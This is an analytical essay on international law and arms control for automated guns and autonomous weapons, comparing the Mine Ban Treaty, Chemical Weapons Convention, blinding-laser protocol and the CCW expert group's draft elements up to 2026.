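The argument from lawful use is much weaker for a gun that fires by itself. Landowners once set "spring guns", which a trespasser fired by walking into a wire. Britain outlawed most of them in 1827. In 1971 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a man who had broken into an empty farmhouse and been shot by a shotgun wired to a bedroom door. Courts and lawmakers restricted these guns without restricting hunting rifles. Armies have a stronger argument for using them, because a sentry gun can guard a base or border without exposing a soldier to snipers.

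The equipment that automates a gun is also not itself a firearm. The Firearms Protocol covers parts only if they are specifically designed for a firearm and "essential to its operation", such as the barrel. A motorised mount is not essential, because a rifle works without one. The Arms Trade Treaty covers parts only when the buyer could assemble a listed weapon from them, and Control Arms counts just 53 parties that regulate parts at all. The components are also easy to find. Hobbyists have used webcams and free software to build turrets for paintball guns, and in January 2025 OpenAI cut off a developer who had connected its model to a motorised rifle that responded to spoken commands.

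Export officials have partly solved this problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list includes special gun mountings and optical weapon sights with electronic image processing, so its members already license some of this equipment, although they are free to approve sales. It is evidently possible to define a military mount, although no definition will cover a webcam on a bracket.

The last explanation is how the UN divides its work. The International Tracing Instrument defines small arms and light weapons as "man-portable", meaning one person can carry them or a small crew can handle them. A heavy machine gun qualifies, but a turret bolted to a tower probably does not, even if it holds the same gun. Different diplomats discuss autonomy, in the CCW's expert group. Small-arms officials can reasonably leave sentry guns to that group, whose draft covers autonomous weapons of every size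 but is not yet binding.

This division of work probably explains most of the silence at the small-arms meetings. It does not explain why the CCW talks have produced no treaty, but that failure affects autonomous tanks and aircraft as much as guns. Governments have also faced little public pressure. Automated guns have few known victims, since a person still fires nearly all of them, whereas mines had killed and maimed large numbers of civilians before governments banned them.

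### A gun that fires when it detects a person

An army could fix a rifle to a post beside a border path and connect the trigger to a sensor, so that the rifle shoots anyone who walks past. The effect would be much like that of a mine, so the Mine Ban Treaty is the natural place to look for a rule.

The treaty defines a mine as a munition that is placed under, on or near the ground or another surface, and is designed "to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person or vehicle. A mine is anti-personnel if a person sets it off and it will injure, incapacitate or kill someone. The rifle is near the ground, a person's presence triggers it, and it kills. But on an ordinary reading it is not a mine, because it does not explode. The powder in the cartridge burns and drives out a bullet, and the rifle is ready to fire again.

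The difference between a banned mine and an automated gun can be small. From the early 1970s, East German guards fitted tens of thousands of SM-70 devices to the fence facing West Germany. When someone disturbed a wire, an explosive charge in a metal funnel fired steel fragments along the fence. Germans called these "self-shooting devices", but the Mine Ban Treaty would almost certainly prohibit them today because the charge exploded. If a rifle replaced the funnel, the treaty would no longer cover the device, even though it would be no safer to approach.

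A hidden gun might also break the restrictions on booby traps in the CCW's protocol on mines. The protocol defines a booby trap as a device that works unexpectedly when someone approaches an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. A shotgun wired to a door fits that definition, but a sentry gun behind a fence with warning signs does not.

Under the Arms Trade Treaty, the rifle counts as a small arm whether a person or a sensor fires it. If a company exports the complete system, its government must assess the risk of misuse and could take the automatic trigger into account. If the company exports only the post, sensor and trigger motor, the treaty probably does not apply, because nobody can assemble a rifle from those parts. Putting the gun on a robot could change the category, because an armoured, self-propelled vehicle with a gun of at least 12.5 mm counts as an armoured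 combat vehicle. A robot with a 12.7 mm machine gun could therefore qualify. A robot with an ordinary rifle would not, though the rifle would still count as a small arm.

The test in the CCW expert group's September 2026 text is whether a combination of weapons and components can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, regardless of calibre or whether it explodes. A turret that recognises a human shape, aims and fires clearly meets this test. The army could not exempt it by arguing that it had already chosen "anyone on the path" as the target, because the exclusion in the text requires a specific target or group. A government could argue that the simple rifle on a post does not meet the test, because a sensor that reacts to any movement does not identify anything. The ICRC would still count the rifle as an autonomous weapon, since its own definition includes mines.

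| Rule or proposal | Fixed rifle with a motion sensor | Turret that recognises people and fires | Turret that alerts a guard, who fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Covers export of the gun | Covers export of the gun | Covers export of the gun |
| CCW expert group's text | Debatable | Covered | Not covered, unless it also has an automatic mode |
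| ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The two agreements in force do not address what is unusual about the weapon, because the Arms Trade Treaty treats all three versions alike and the Mine Ban Treaty probably covers none of them.

### Adding to old agreements or writing a new ban

Governments could add automated guns to existing agreements. The Programme of Action's expert group could put them on its agenda for 2028 and recommend serial numbers for military mounts and aiming computers. Its discussions of 3D printing offer a precedent. According to the group's chair, some states have made it a crime to distribute, download or possess digital designs for guns. Governments could treat software that turns a rifle into a sentry gun the same way.

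Progress would be slow. Plastic frames appeared on pistols in 1970. Nicolin and colleagues trace the programme's discussions of their markings back to 2015, yet the group is still working on recommendations. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the group's final session, an Interpol official warns that countries still define firearms and controlled components differently, which can decide whether police can request a trace. A serial number on a mount would help in such cases but would not stop any army from buying the mount.

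The Arms Trade Treaty offers a quicker route, because it encourages parties to control more than the minimum. Each party could add gun mounts and targeting computers to its national list without waiting for the others, perhaps by copying the Wassenaar entries. The parties also plan to adopt a five-year strategy by 2027, which could make adding these items a shared goal. An amendment would need a three-quarters vote if consensus failed, and would bind only the states that accepted it. South Korea is a party and would have to apply any rule it accepted to its sentry guns. Israel and Turkey have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

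Even with better export controls, every country could still build and use automated guns. The alternative is to cover them in a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC proposes. Negotiators would then not have to decide whether a turret is portable or whether its computer is part of a firearm. The ban would not cover remote weapon stations or computerised sights, because a person chooses the target. It would also be easier to apply to sentry guns than to many drones, because a drone designed to attack tanks might also be able to attack people, while a machine gun set up to detect people on a footpath is clearly meant to target them.

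South Korea has stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from North Korea, so it would probably be among the hardest countries to persuade. The ban would also be hard to verify, because a turret that waits for a guard's command can look identical to one that doesn't and differ only in its software. Inspectors could at least find a fixed gun again and ask for a demonstration.

The two approaches would work best together. A ban would determine what armies may do with sentry guns, while export controls would make it harder for armed groups to buy good ones. Neither would do much to stop someone from building a crude version at home with a hunting rifle and a webcam. That would have to be handled by national criminal laws, like the one Britain passed against spring guns two centuries ago.

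## Mines, blinding lasers and chemical weapons as other models

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers apply the same rules to every member, so their negotiators never had to decide which states could keep the weapons. That question would be very hard to settle for autonomous weapons.

### Chemical weapons: a ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so industry can keep using toxic chemicals. Phosgene, for example, caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, but factories now use it to make plastics, and an outright ban would have closed them. Under the Convention, every toxic chemical, including any not yet invented, counts as a weapon, and so do the ingredients for making it, unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds only types and quantities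 that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical attack.

Purpose is hard to inspect, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine how closely inspectors look.

| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no use except as a weapon | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
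| 2 | Some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declarations and inspections above set quantities, and almost no trade with non-members |
| 3 | Made in bulk for industry | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, and end-use assurances from non-members |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban also covers chemicals that are not on its schedules. Chlorine is not listed, because waterworks everywhere need it, but an army that fills a bomb with chlorine still breaks the treaty.

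The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. Its inspectors confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that eight countries had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The inspectors also make a few hundred routine visits a year to civilian chemical plants, usually with two to five days' notice, to check that the plants match their declarations.

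A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. The accused state may not refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. To protect secrets, the host may cover equipment, shut down computers and limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. The procedure balances transparency and security, but no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser risks a retaliatory request, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

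Chemical companies helped make the Chemical Weapons Convention workable. From the late 1980s they opened plants for trial inspections, which showed negotiators how to protect trade secrets, and in 1997 the main American trade association lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The companies had little weapons business to lose. The industry had also been embarrassed when Iraq bought ingredients for its poison gas from Western firms. In addition, the convention's trade restrictions would have hurt American exporters if the United States had stayed out. Makers of civilian robots, cameras and chips are in a similar position today, but companies that sell armed drones are not, because a treaty would restrict their main product.

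### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped ship them out and destroy them.

Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. International investigators later held its forces responsible for more attacks, several with chlorine. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the investigators linked it chemically to Syria's old stockpile. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate at the UN Security Council. In response, the convention's members voted by majority in 2018 to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 to suspend Syria's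 voting rights. Inspectors gained broad access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The following year the OPCW estimated that the programme might have involved more than 100 sites, compared with the 27 that Assad's government had declared.

The Chemical Weapons Convention probably kept most of Syria's poison gas from being used, though it took a threat of force to get Syria to join. Its members can also act without the Security Council, which partly avoids the veto that has so often blocked enforcement of the NPT. But naming a culprit requires evidence. Laboratories can identify traces of sarin, whereas the wounds from a drone strike don't show whether the drone chose its own target or a pilot steered it.

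### Would a purpose rule work for autonomous weapons?

A rule based on purpose would protect civilian work well. A farmer's drone that recognises weeds and a weapon that recognises soldiers may share much of their software, but only the weapon would be illegal. A treaty could also sort items into schedules by risk, with complete munitions that hunt people in the first, military guidance modules in the second and mass-market chips in the third.

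The chemical ban's rule separates military from civilian uses, but a rule for autonomous weapons would have to separate one military use from another, which is harder. An army that owns a tank-hunting munition intends it as a weapon, so the munition's legality would depend on whether the army will let it attack only with an operator's approval. A government could easily claim that it will. The chemical ban avoids this problem by forbidding all chemical warfare, so an army cannot justify holding sarin by promising to use it only in permitted attacks.

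Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law, writes for the Hoover Institution that inspectors could count chemical stockpiles, but algorithms leave few physical traces. She adds that efforts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power. Chemical weapons never became central, because gas drifts with the wind and well-equipped troops can protect themselves.

### Mines: a ban without inspectors

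The Mine Ban Treaty came about because states failed to agree on a ban within the CCW. A review conference that ended in May 1996 could agree only on restrictions, such as a rule that anti-personnel mines must be detectable. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

The Ottawa talks had different rules. Only governments that supported a ban could take part fully, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for its mines in Korea. When the others refused, it withdrew its proposals and did not sign. China, India and Russia had stayed away. The remaining governments adopted the text in September 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December.

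Campaigners had spent years changing how governments saw mines, which most armies regarded as cheap, effective and legal. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, founded in 1992, grew to more than a thousand groups, and Diana, Princess of Wales, brought it a great deal of publicity. The ICRC collected figures from its field hospitals on how many people mines were maiming. Other studies cast doubt on whether mines had ever made much difference to the outcome of a war.

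Members of the treaty may not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks, apart from a few mines for training, and ten years to clear mined land, though many have needed extensions. They report on their progress every year. The treaty has no inspectorate. Members can vote to send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, but they never have. The campaign does much of the monitoring and publishes an annual report called Landmine Monitor.

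The mine ban treaty has had its clearest effect on stockpiles, with members destroying more than 55 million mines. Open trade has also almost stopped, and the number of countries that make mines has fallen from about 50 to around a dozen.

The casualty figures are more ambiguous. Landmine Monitor recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, about 3,300 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. The treaty contributed to the early fall, as did clearance work and the end of several wars. Much of the later rise came from fighting in countries such as Syria, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Ukraine, and from homemade mines laid by armed groups. The treaty shrank the supply of factory-made mines but could not stop insurgents from building their own. An autonomous weapons treaty would have the same weakness if armed groups could assemble them from commercial parts.

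The recent departures from the mine ban show another limit. Still, the treaty led most of the world's armies to destroy a weapon they had used for decades, even though it has no inspectors and China, Russia and the United States have not joined. Mines suited this approach because a government can blow up its stock in front of journalists and cannot quickly replace it, but a state that deletes an autonomous mode from its drones can restore it from a copy.

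*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, argues that the earlier CCW restrictions on mines are a better model and bases its framework for autonomous weapons on them. Many governments found those restrictions inadequate, partly because mines stay deadly for decades after people forget where they are. A drone's search usually ends within hours, so limits on time and place might work better for drones than they did for mines.

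### Blinding lasers: a ban before use

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland began to press for a ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers. A legal memorandum reproduced in the ICRC's casebook cites the failure of two Swedish proposals in 1988 as a sign that such a ban had no international support. The ICRC then held four expert meetings on what the weapons would do to people. By early 1995 two types of anti-personnel laser were on sale, which made them harder to dismiss as science fiction, and the American defence department dropped both its opposition and its own programme. The CCW's members adopted the ban that October, before any army was known to have used such a weapon in combat.

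The protocol is very narrow. France and Germany wanted to forbid deliberate blinding as a method of war, but the United States and Britain insisted on covering only weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and they prevailed. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or damage a tank's sights, even if the beam happens to blind the gunner.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons also forbids members to transfer these weapons to "any State or non-State entity". The nuclear-weapon states make a similar promise in Article I of the NPT, but the protocol binds every member to it. The protocol does not forbid members to build or own the weapons, and it provides for no inspections. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counted 110 parties in July 2024.

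Negotiators could copy the transfer clause into an agreement on autonomous weapons almost word for word. It would stop legal sales to both armies and militias without creating a privileged group of states. States that already make the weapons would still have an advantage in practice, and exporters would lose sales. States would most easily accept the clause for a narrow category, such as small drones that hunt people. The words "specifically designed" would be harder to copy, because the CCW's expert group has rejected tests based on what a weapon was designed for.

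Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls the laser ban by far the most successful prohibition of a new type of weapon, but thinks it succeeded for reasons that do not apply to autonomous weapons. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they had an alternative, since lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily often serve the same purpose. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, can work where no person could survive or react in time, and nobody knows what they will eventually be able to do.

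### Why some weapons resist regulation

Crootof's argument draws on a wider search for patterns. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, looked at attempts to control weapons from the crossbow to the atomic bomb and identified six traits that seem to matter:

- **Effectiveness.** States rarely give up a weapon that works, especially one that reaches enemies they could not reach before. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons cause terrible suffering but are still legal against soldiers.
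- **Novelty.** The record is mixed. Armies readily accept improved versions of familiar weapons and are more suspicious of new kinds, but they often prefer to wait and see before accepting limits.
- **Deployment.** A weapon that armies have not yet fielded is easier to ban. Armies that already have a weapon may accept limits on its use.
- **Medical compatibility.** Weapons that frustrate ordinary treatment are easier to ban, such as those whose fragments do not show up on X-rays.
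- **Disruptiveness.** Powers that benefit from the existing order often try to ban a weapon that threatens it, and nearly always fail. The medieval Church's ban on the crossbow, a threat to mounted nobles, had little effect.
- **Notoriety.** Public disgust helps, and a patient campaign can create it.

Autonomous weapons do badly on most of these. They can attack where jamming has cut a pilot's radio link, they threaten expensive tanks and ships, and they cause ordinary wounds that field hospitals know how to treat. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, found that some of their traits favoured a specific treaty and others worked against it, but thought one unlikely in the immediate future, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence that they are effective, which makes a ban harder.

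Crootof combined Watts's findings with her own into a list of twelve conditions. In her account, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, replaceable, familiar, already regulated in some form, unlikely to disrupt society or warfare, absent from existing arsenals, needlessly cruel, inherently indiscriminate and notorious enough to prompt civil society campaigns. It also helps if states are committed to the ban, its scope is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations. Only one of the twelve, an active civil society campaign, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015. The CCW expert group's description of the weapons has since clarified the possible scope of a ban, but that scope is still far from narrow.

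These theories explain the past better than they predict the future. They rest on a small number of cases, and nobody knows how much weight each trait deserves. Effectiveness is also partly a matter of opinion. Armies considered mines indispensable until campaigners persuaded many governments that they were not. Watts accepts that politics, timing and even personalities can outweigh a weapon's traits, and that states may accept limits on a weapon's use even when they would not accept a ban.

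Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. The 1988 memorandum found no support for a laser ban, but states adopted one seven years later. *Killer Instinct Lethal Autonomous Weapons in the Modern Battle Landscape*, a law review note from 2017, predicted a treaty on autonomous weapons "within the next few years".

### Douglas's six factors, updated

Douglas compared autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons, mines and blinding lasers in 2023. He examined six factors:

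1. whether a well-publicised use of the weapon has created a striking image
2. whether the weapon has a legitimate or valuable dual use
3. how much military or strategic value states place on it
4. how long and how widely armies deployed it before regulation
5. how likely armed groups or rogue states are to use it
6. how campaigners frame the case against it

He argued that people placed a high value on autonomous weapons and gave little weight to their drawbacks. He therefore forecast that no treaty would come soon, and that any eventual treaty would probably start with non-proliferation.

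Douglas could still write that armies had not widely deployed autonomous weapons. The table below applies his factors to the situation in late 2026. The ratings are rough and are not his own.

| Factor | Situation in late 2026 | Effect on the chances of a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Public image | Drone footage is everywhere, but no confirmed attack has made autonomy itself notorious | Unfavourable |
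| Dual use | Finished weapons have no civilian use, but their chips, cameras and software do | Mixed |
| Strategic value | Higher than in 2023, because jamming has made drones that can finish an attack alone more useful | More unfavourable |
| Deployment | Guidance modules are common in Ukraine, and some drones reportedly search for targets themselves | Unfavourable for a preventive ban, unclear for other rules |
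| Proliferation risk | Higher, as parts are cheap and armed groups already use simpler drones | More favourable |
| Framing | "Killer robots" is memorable but suggests science fiction | Mixed |

Deployment has changed most. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 drone guidance kits under an American contract. A pilot still chooses the target, but the kits give the drone a computer and camera, which are much of what it would need to search for targets itself. States banned blinding lasers before anyone had invested in them, but they have largely lost the chance to do the same with autonomous weapons.

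A treaty can ban a weapon that is already widely deployed, as happened with mines after decades of use. But governments turned against them because mines had many identifiable victims. An autonomous drone's victims would be hard to tell apart from a piloted drone's, so the public might not connect their deaths with autonomy even if there were many.

The strategic value of autonomy has probably risen too, though there are other ways to counter jamming. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so a human pilot can control them without radio. If cheap alternatives like this worked well enough, armies would give up less by accepting limits on autonomy. But the cable limits a drone's range and can snag, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

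Proliferation risk is the only factor that has become more favourable, which fits Douglas's expectation that a treaty would begin there. Governments have not taken that approach so far. His other forecast, that a treaty was not close, has held up well.

### Changing the campaign

The history of mines suggests that campaigning, and not only a weapon's traits, affects whether the weapon is restricted. In 2020, two German political scientists compared the campaign against killer robots with the earlier ones on mines and lasers, and found that it relied too much on methods designed for different weapons. The earlier campaigns had simple messages about a recognisable object and injury, such as "mines maim civilians" and "blinding is cruel". Autonomy has no single recognisable form, because engineers can add it to many weapons, and it causes no typical wound.

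They recommended that campaigners make three changes. The first was to rely less on the claim that the weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, because better technology might one day make it false, and more on the claim that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. The second was to ask for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. The third was to push for majority voting inside the CCW before taking the issue elsewhere.

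The proposed duty suits a changing technology, since it does not require a list of forbidden weapons. It would do little for non-proliferation, since it governs only how armies use the weapons. The dignity argument is more contentious. Critics can reply that being killed by an artillery shell is no more dignified than being killed by an algorithm, and that a more accurate machine might kill fewer people. Supporters answer that a person at least takes responsibility for firing the shell at someone. The argument also applies only to attacks on people, so it supports the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting humans better than it supports a treaty that covers ship guns and radar-hunting drones.

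Campaigners against autonomous weapons have been patient with the CCW. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, they had stayed for two conference cycles over ten years, whereas the mine and cluster munition campaigns each left after one failed conference. Campaigners are also reconsidering their methods, and Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) offers messaging, partnership and tactical strategies for adapting such campaigns to harder times.

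### Do precedents already supply a treaty?

Human Rights Watch's memorandum *Precedent for Preemption* presented the laser protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons. It conceded that blinding lasers were a much narrower weapon, but argued that the sweeping effects of autonomous weapons made an early ban more urgent. Crootof replied that urgency does not make states more willing to give up a weapon.

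In 2020 Human Rights Watch made a broader case, that existing law and principles offer a precedent for every element of a treaty:

| Proposed element | Main precedents |
|---|---|
| General duty to keep meaningful human control | The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which states a general duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and then adds detailed rules |
| Ban on weapons that always operate without such control | The Mine Ban Treaty, and UN warnings from 1969 that chemical and biological weapons are uncontrollable |
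| Ban on selecting people by sensor data | Human rights law on dignity and discrimination |
| Protection for civilian technology | The chemical and biological weapons conventions |
| Meaning of human control | Themes in 36 sets of principles on AI from governments, companies and civil society |

Human Rights Watch accepts that no single treaty is a complete model. But it argues that drafters could draw on existing treaties, and that having these models should make a new treaty easier to agree on, politically as well as legally.

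The legal part of this claim is persuasive. The laser protocol is also evidence against the common fear that banning a weapon will block other uses of its technology, because surgeons and armies kept using lasers for other purposes after the ban. The political part is weaker, because agreement on a definition in September 2026 did not lead states to open formal negotiations that November.

Some of the precedents also depended on conditions that autonomous weapons lack. An expert can usually tell a banned mine from a command-detonated one by examining the fuse, but no similar examination shows whether a drone will attack without its operator's command. Verification is the largest gap. The Human Rights Watch report has chapters on prohibitions, positive duties and human control, but none on inspections, although inspections most distinguish the chemical weapons treaty from those on mines and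 blinding lasers.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Crootof opposed relying on the laser ban but wanted new law, ideally a framework convention with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation. States could then agree on the easier parts first. For example, they could adopt a protocol against arming militias before agreeing on how much human control an army must keep.

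History gives some support for starting with a modest text. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 covered only small explosive projectiles, but in 1899 it helped governments argue for a ban on bullets that expand in the body. Britain objected, then accepted the ban in 1907. The 1899 conference also imposed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When states renewed that ban in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it, because aircraft had begun to look useful. The idea that law should limit bombing survived, but governments did not adopt detailed treaty rules to protect civilians from air attack until 1977, long after bombers had destroyed much of Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo.

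## The UN negotiations on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), with its separate protocols, already has the structure that Crootof recommends. Its parties have added only two new protocols since 1980, on blinding lasers in 1995 and on unexploded munitions in 2003.

### How a protocol comes about

A new protocol normally goes through four stages:

1. The parties agree on a mandate, either at their annual meeting or at a review conference, which they hold about every five years.
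2. An expert group drafts the text.
3. The parties adopt it.
4. Each government decides whether to join, and the protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth has done so.

A protocol needs consensus on its mandate, its draft and its adoption, meaning that no party formally objects. A single government can therefore stop it at any of these stages. Once a protocol is adopted, each party can decide for itself whether to join. Russia can therefore block a protocol for all 128 parties even though it would not have to join.

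Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a conference on a proposed protocol. The conference must still adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus.

The rule can also stop weak agreements. In 2011 the United States, supported by Russia, China and other large military powers, wanted a protocol prohibiting only older cluster munitions. About 50 governments refused, mostly because they had already banned nearly all cluster munitions in a separate treaty and thought the protocol would make newer ones look acceptable.

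A government can delay the talks without arguing about weapons, because the parties also adopt their agenda and rules of procedure by consensus. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to the agenda of the expert group on autonomous weapons, and the group had to meet informally. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 was supposed to last three days. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that it took 31 minutes, because delegations skipped the general debate and approved only the necessary administrative decisions.

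### From 2013 to the three-year mandate

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, called on governments to stop developing "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on rules, and a group of non-governmental organisations started the campaign Stop Killer Robots. That November the CCW's parties decided to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. They set up the present expert group at the 2016 review conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and it began work in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

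For several years the group produced little beyond the eleven guiding principles of 2019. At the 2021 review conference, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the parties could agree only on further discussions.

The mandate of November 2023 was more specific and required the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" could be a treaty or a voluntary code, so governments that opposed a treaty could take part without conceding anything. The group met for 30 days over three years, and from 2024 it worked on a draft by its chair, Robert in den Bosch.

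Support for moving on to negotiations grew during those three years. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts the number at more than 70 a year later. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half the membership. They could have opened negotiations if the CCW made decisions by majority vote.

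### What the draft elements contain

The first rules in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibit states from using autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and from attacking civilians with any autonomous weapon. All of this is already illegal with any weapon. A more specific rule prohibits using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

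The draft then requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it. Armies should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out by itself. They should be able to deactivate it in time, or build in a self-destruct mechanism. They should ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission, for example by learning from new data during an operation.

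The prohibitions use "shall" or "is prohibited", as a treaty would, while nearly all the practical measures use "should". A government that had some other way to exercise control could therefore sign a treaty with this wording, ignore the practical measures and argue that it had not broken the treaty.

The draft also uses "should" for legal reviews. A government would check whether international law prohibits an autonomous weapon's use in some or all circumstances before deploying it, and again after any change that significantly affects how it identifies, selects and attacks targets. The update that removes the confirmation step from a tank-hunting munition would clearly count as such a change, so this is one of the few passages that deal directly with software. But the army's own government would carry out the review and could keep the result secret. The draft encourages only a voluntary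 exchange of "relevant practices", with allowances for national security and commercial confidentiality.

The draft's main principle on accountability is that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States must keep weapons within a responsible chain of command. They must also have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law, so each state would again investigate itself. States should also train operators and give them controls they can understand.

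### What changed by September 2026

A week after the group adopted its report, In den Bosch told the CCW's parties at a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements were a "monumental result". In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

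Comparing the adopted text with the December draft supports much of this complaint. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, is the main source here for the adopted text.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Prohibits use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | No ban on unpredictable weapons |
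| Limits on an operation | Types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Similar: scale, types of target, duration and area |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction | Deactivation or neutralisation as far as feasible |
| Bias | Measures against biased data and excessive trust in the machine | Similar, and also covers biased AI models |
| Responsibility | Nobody can transfer it to a machine | The same |
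| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the weapon cannot be used lawfully | Apparently dropped |

The final text drops a ban on unpredictable weapons, which is the most important change to the rules on use. The ICRC pointed out that the ban had wide support. In its view, the group failed to agree on specific prohibitions and restrictions and did little more than confirm general principles of humanitarian law. The ICRC also wanted two rules that were never in the December draft: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a limit on other autonomous weapons so that they could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not a school that soldiers are using.

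The report still has some value. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari calls it "a significant diplomatic breakthrough", though he thinks its description of the weapons leaves key questions open. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regrets that the report does not show all the group's progress, but considers it a good enough foundation for negotiating a treaty. Russia, the United States and Austria all consented to its limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, area and running time, which they could do because the report is not binding. The group's 2023 report had already contained similar limits.

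### The clause on making and transferring weapons

The December draft contained one clause that resembled a non-proliferation rule. States were to refrain from "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. They could keep or transfer a few for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

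On 3 September 2026, the day before the group adopted its report, Robert in den Bosch deleted a paragraph on manufacturing. That paragraph was very probably the clause in question, since no other paragraph of the December draft prohibits manufacture. The clause is still worth comparing with Articles I and II of the NPT, because negotiators could bring it back in 2027.

| | NPT, Articles I and II | December 2025 clause |
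|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Five holders promise not to transfer, and all others not to acquire | Every state makes the same promise |
| What it covers | All nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices | Only autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully |
| Helping others | Holders may not help others to get the weapon, and non-holders may not seek help | Not mentioned |
| Exceptions | None | Training and countermeasures |

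Like the transfer rule in the blinding laser protocol, the clause avoids the dispute over recognised holders. Its weakness is that it covers only weapons that can never be used lawfully, and there are hardly any of those. A munition that cannot tell a tank from a bus would be illegal to release over a town, but an army could probably use it lawfully in an empty desert where the only vehicles are enemy tanks. The manufacturer could therefore keep making it and sell it to any government, including one that planned to use it over a town. The clause also would not stop a state from giving a militia autonomous weapons that are lawful in themselves.

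A defender of the clause could reply that it was meant to stop states from stockpiling weapons they could never legally use, not to stop the spread of useful ones. That is a sensible addition to rules on use. Even this limited rule seems to have gone too far to be included in the September text.

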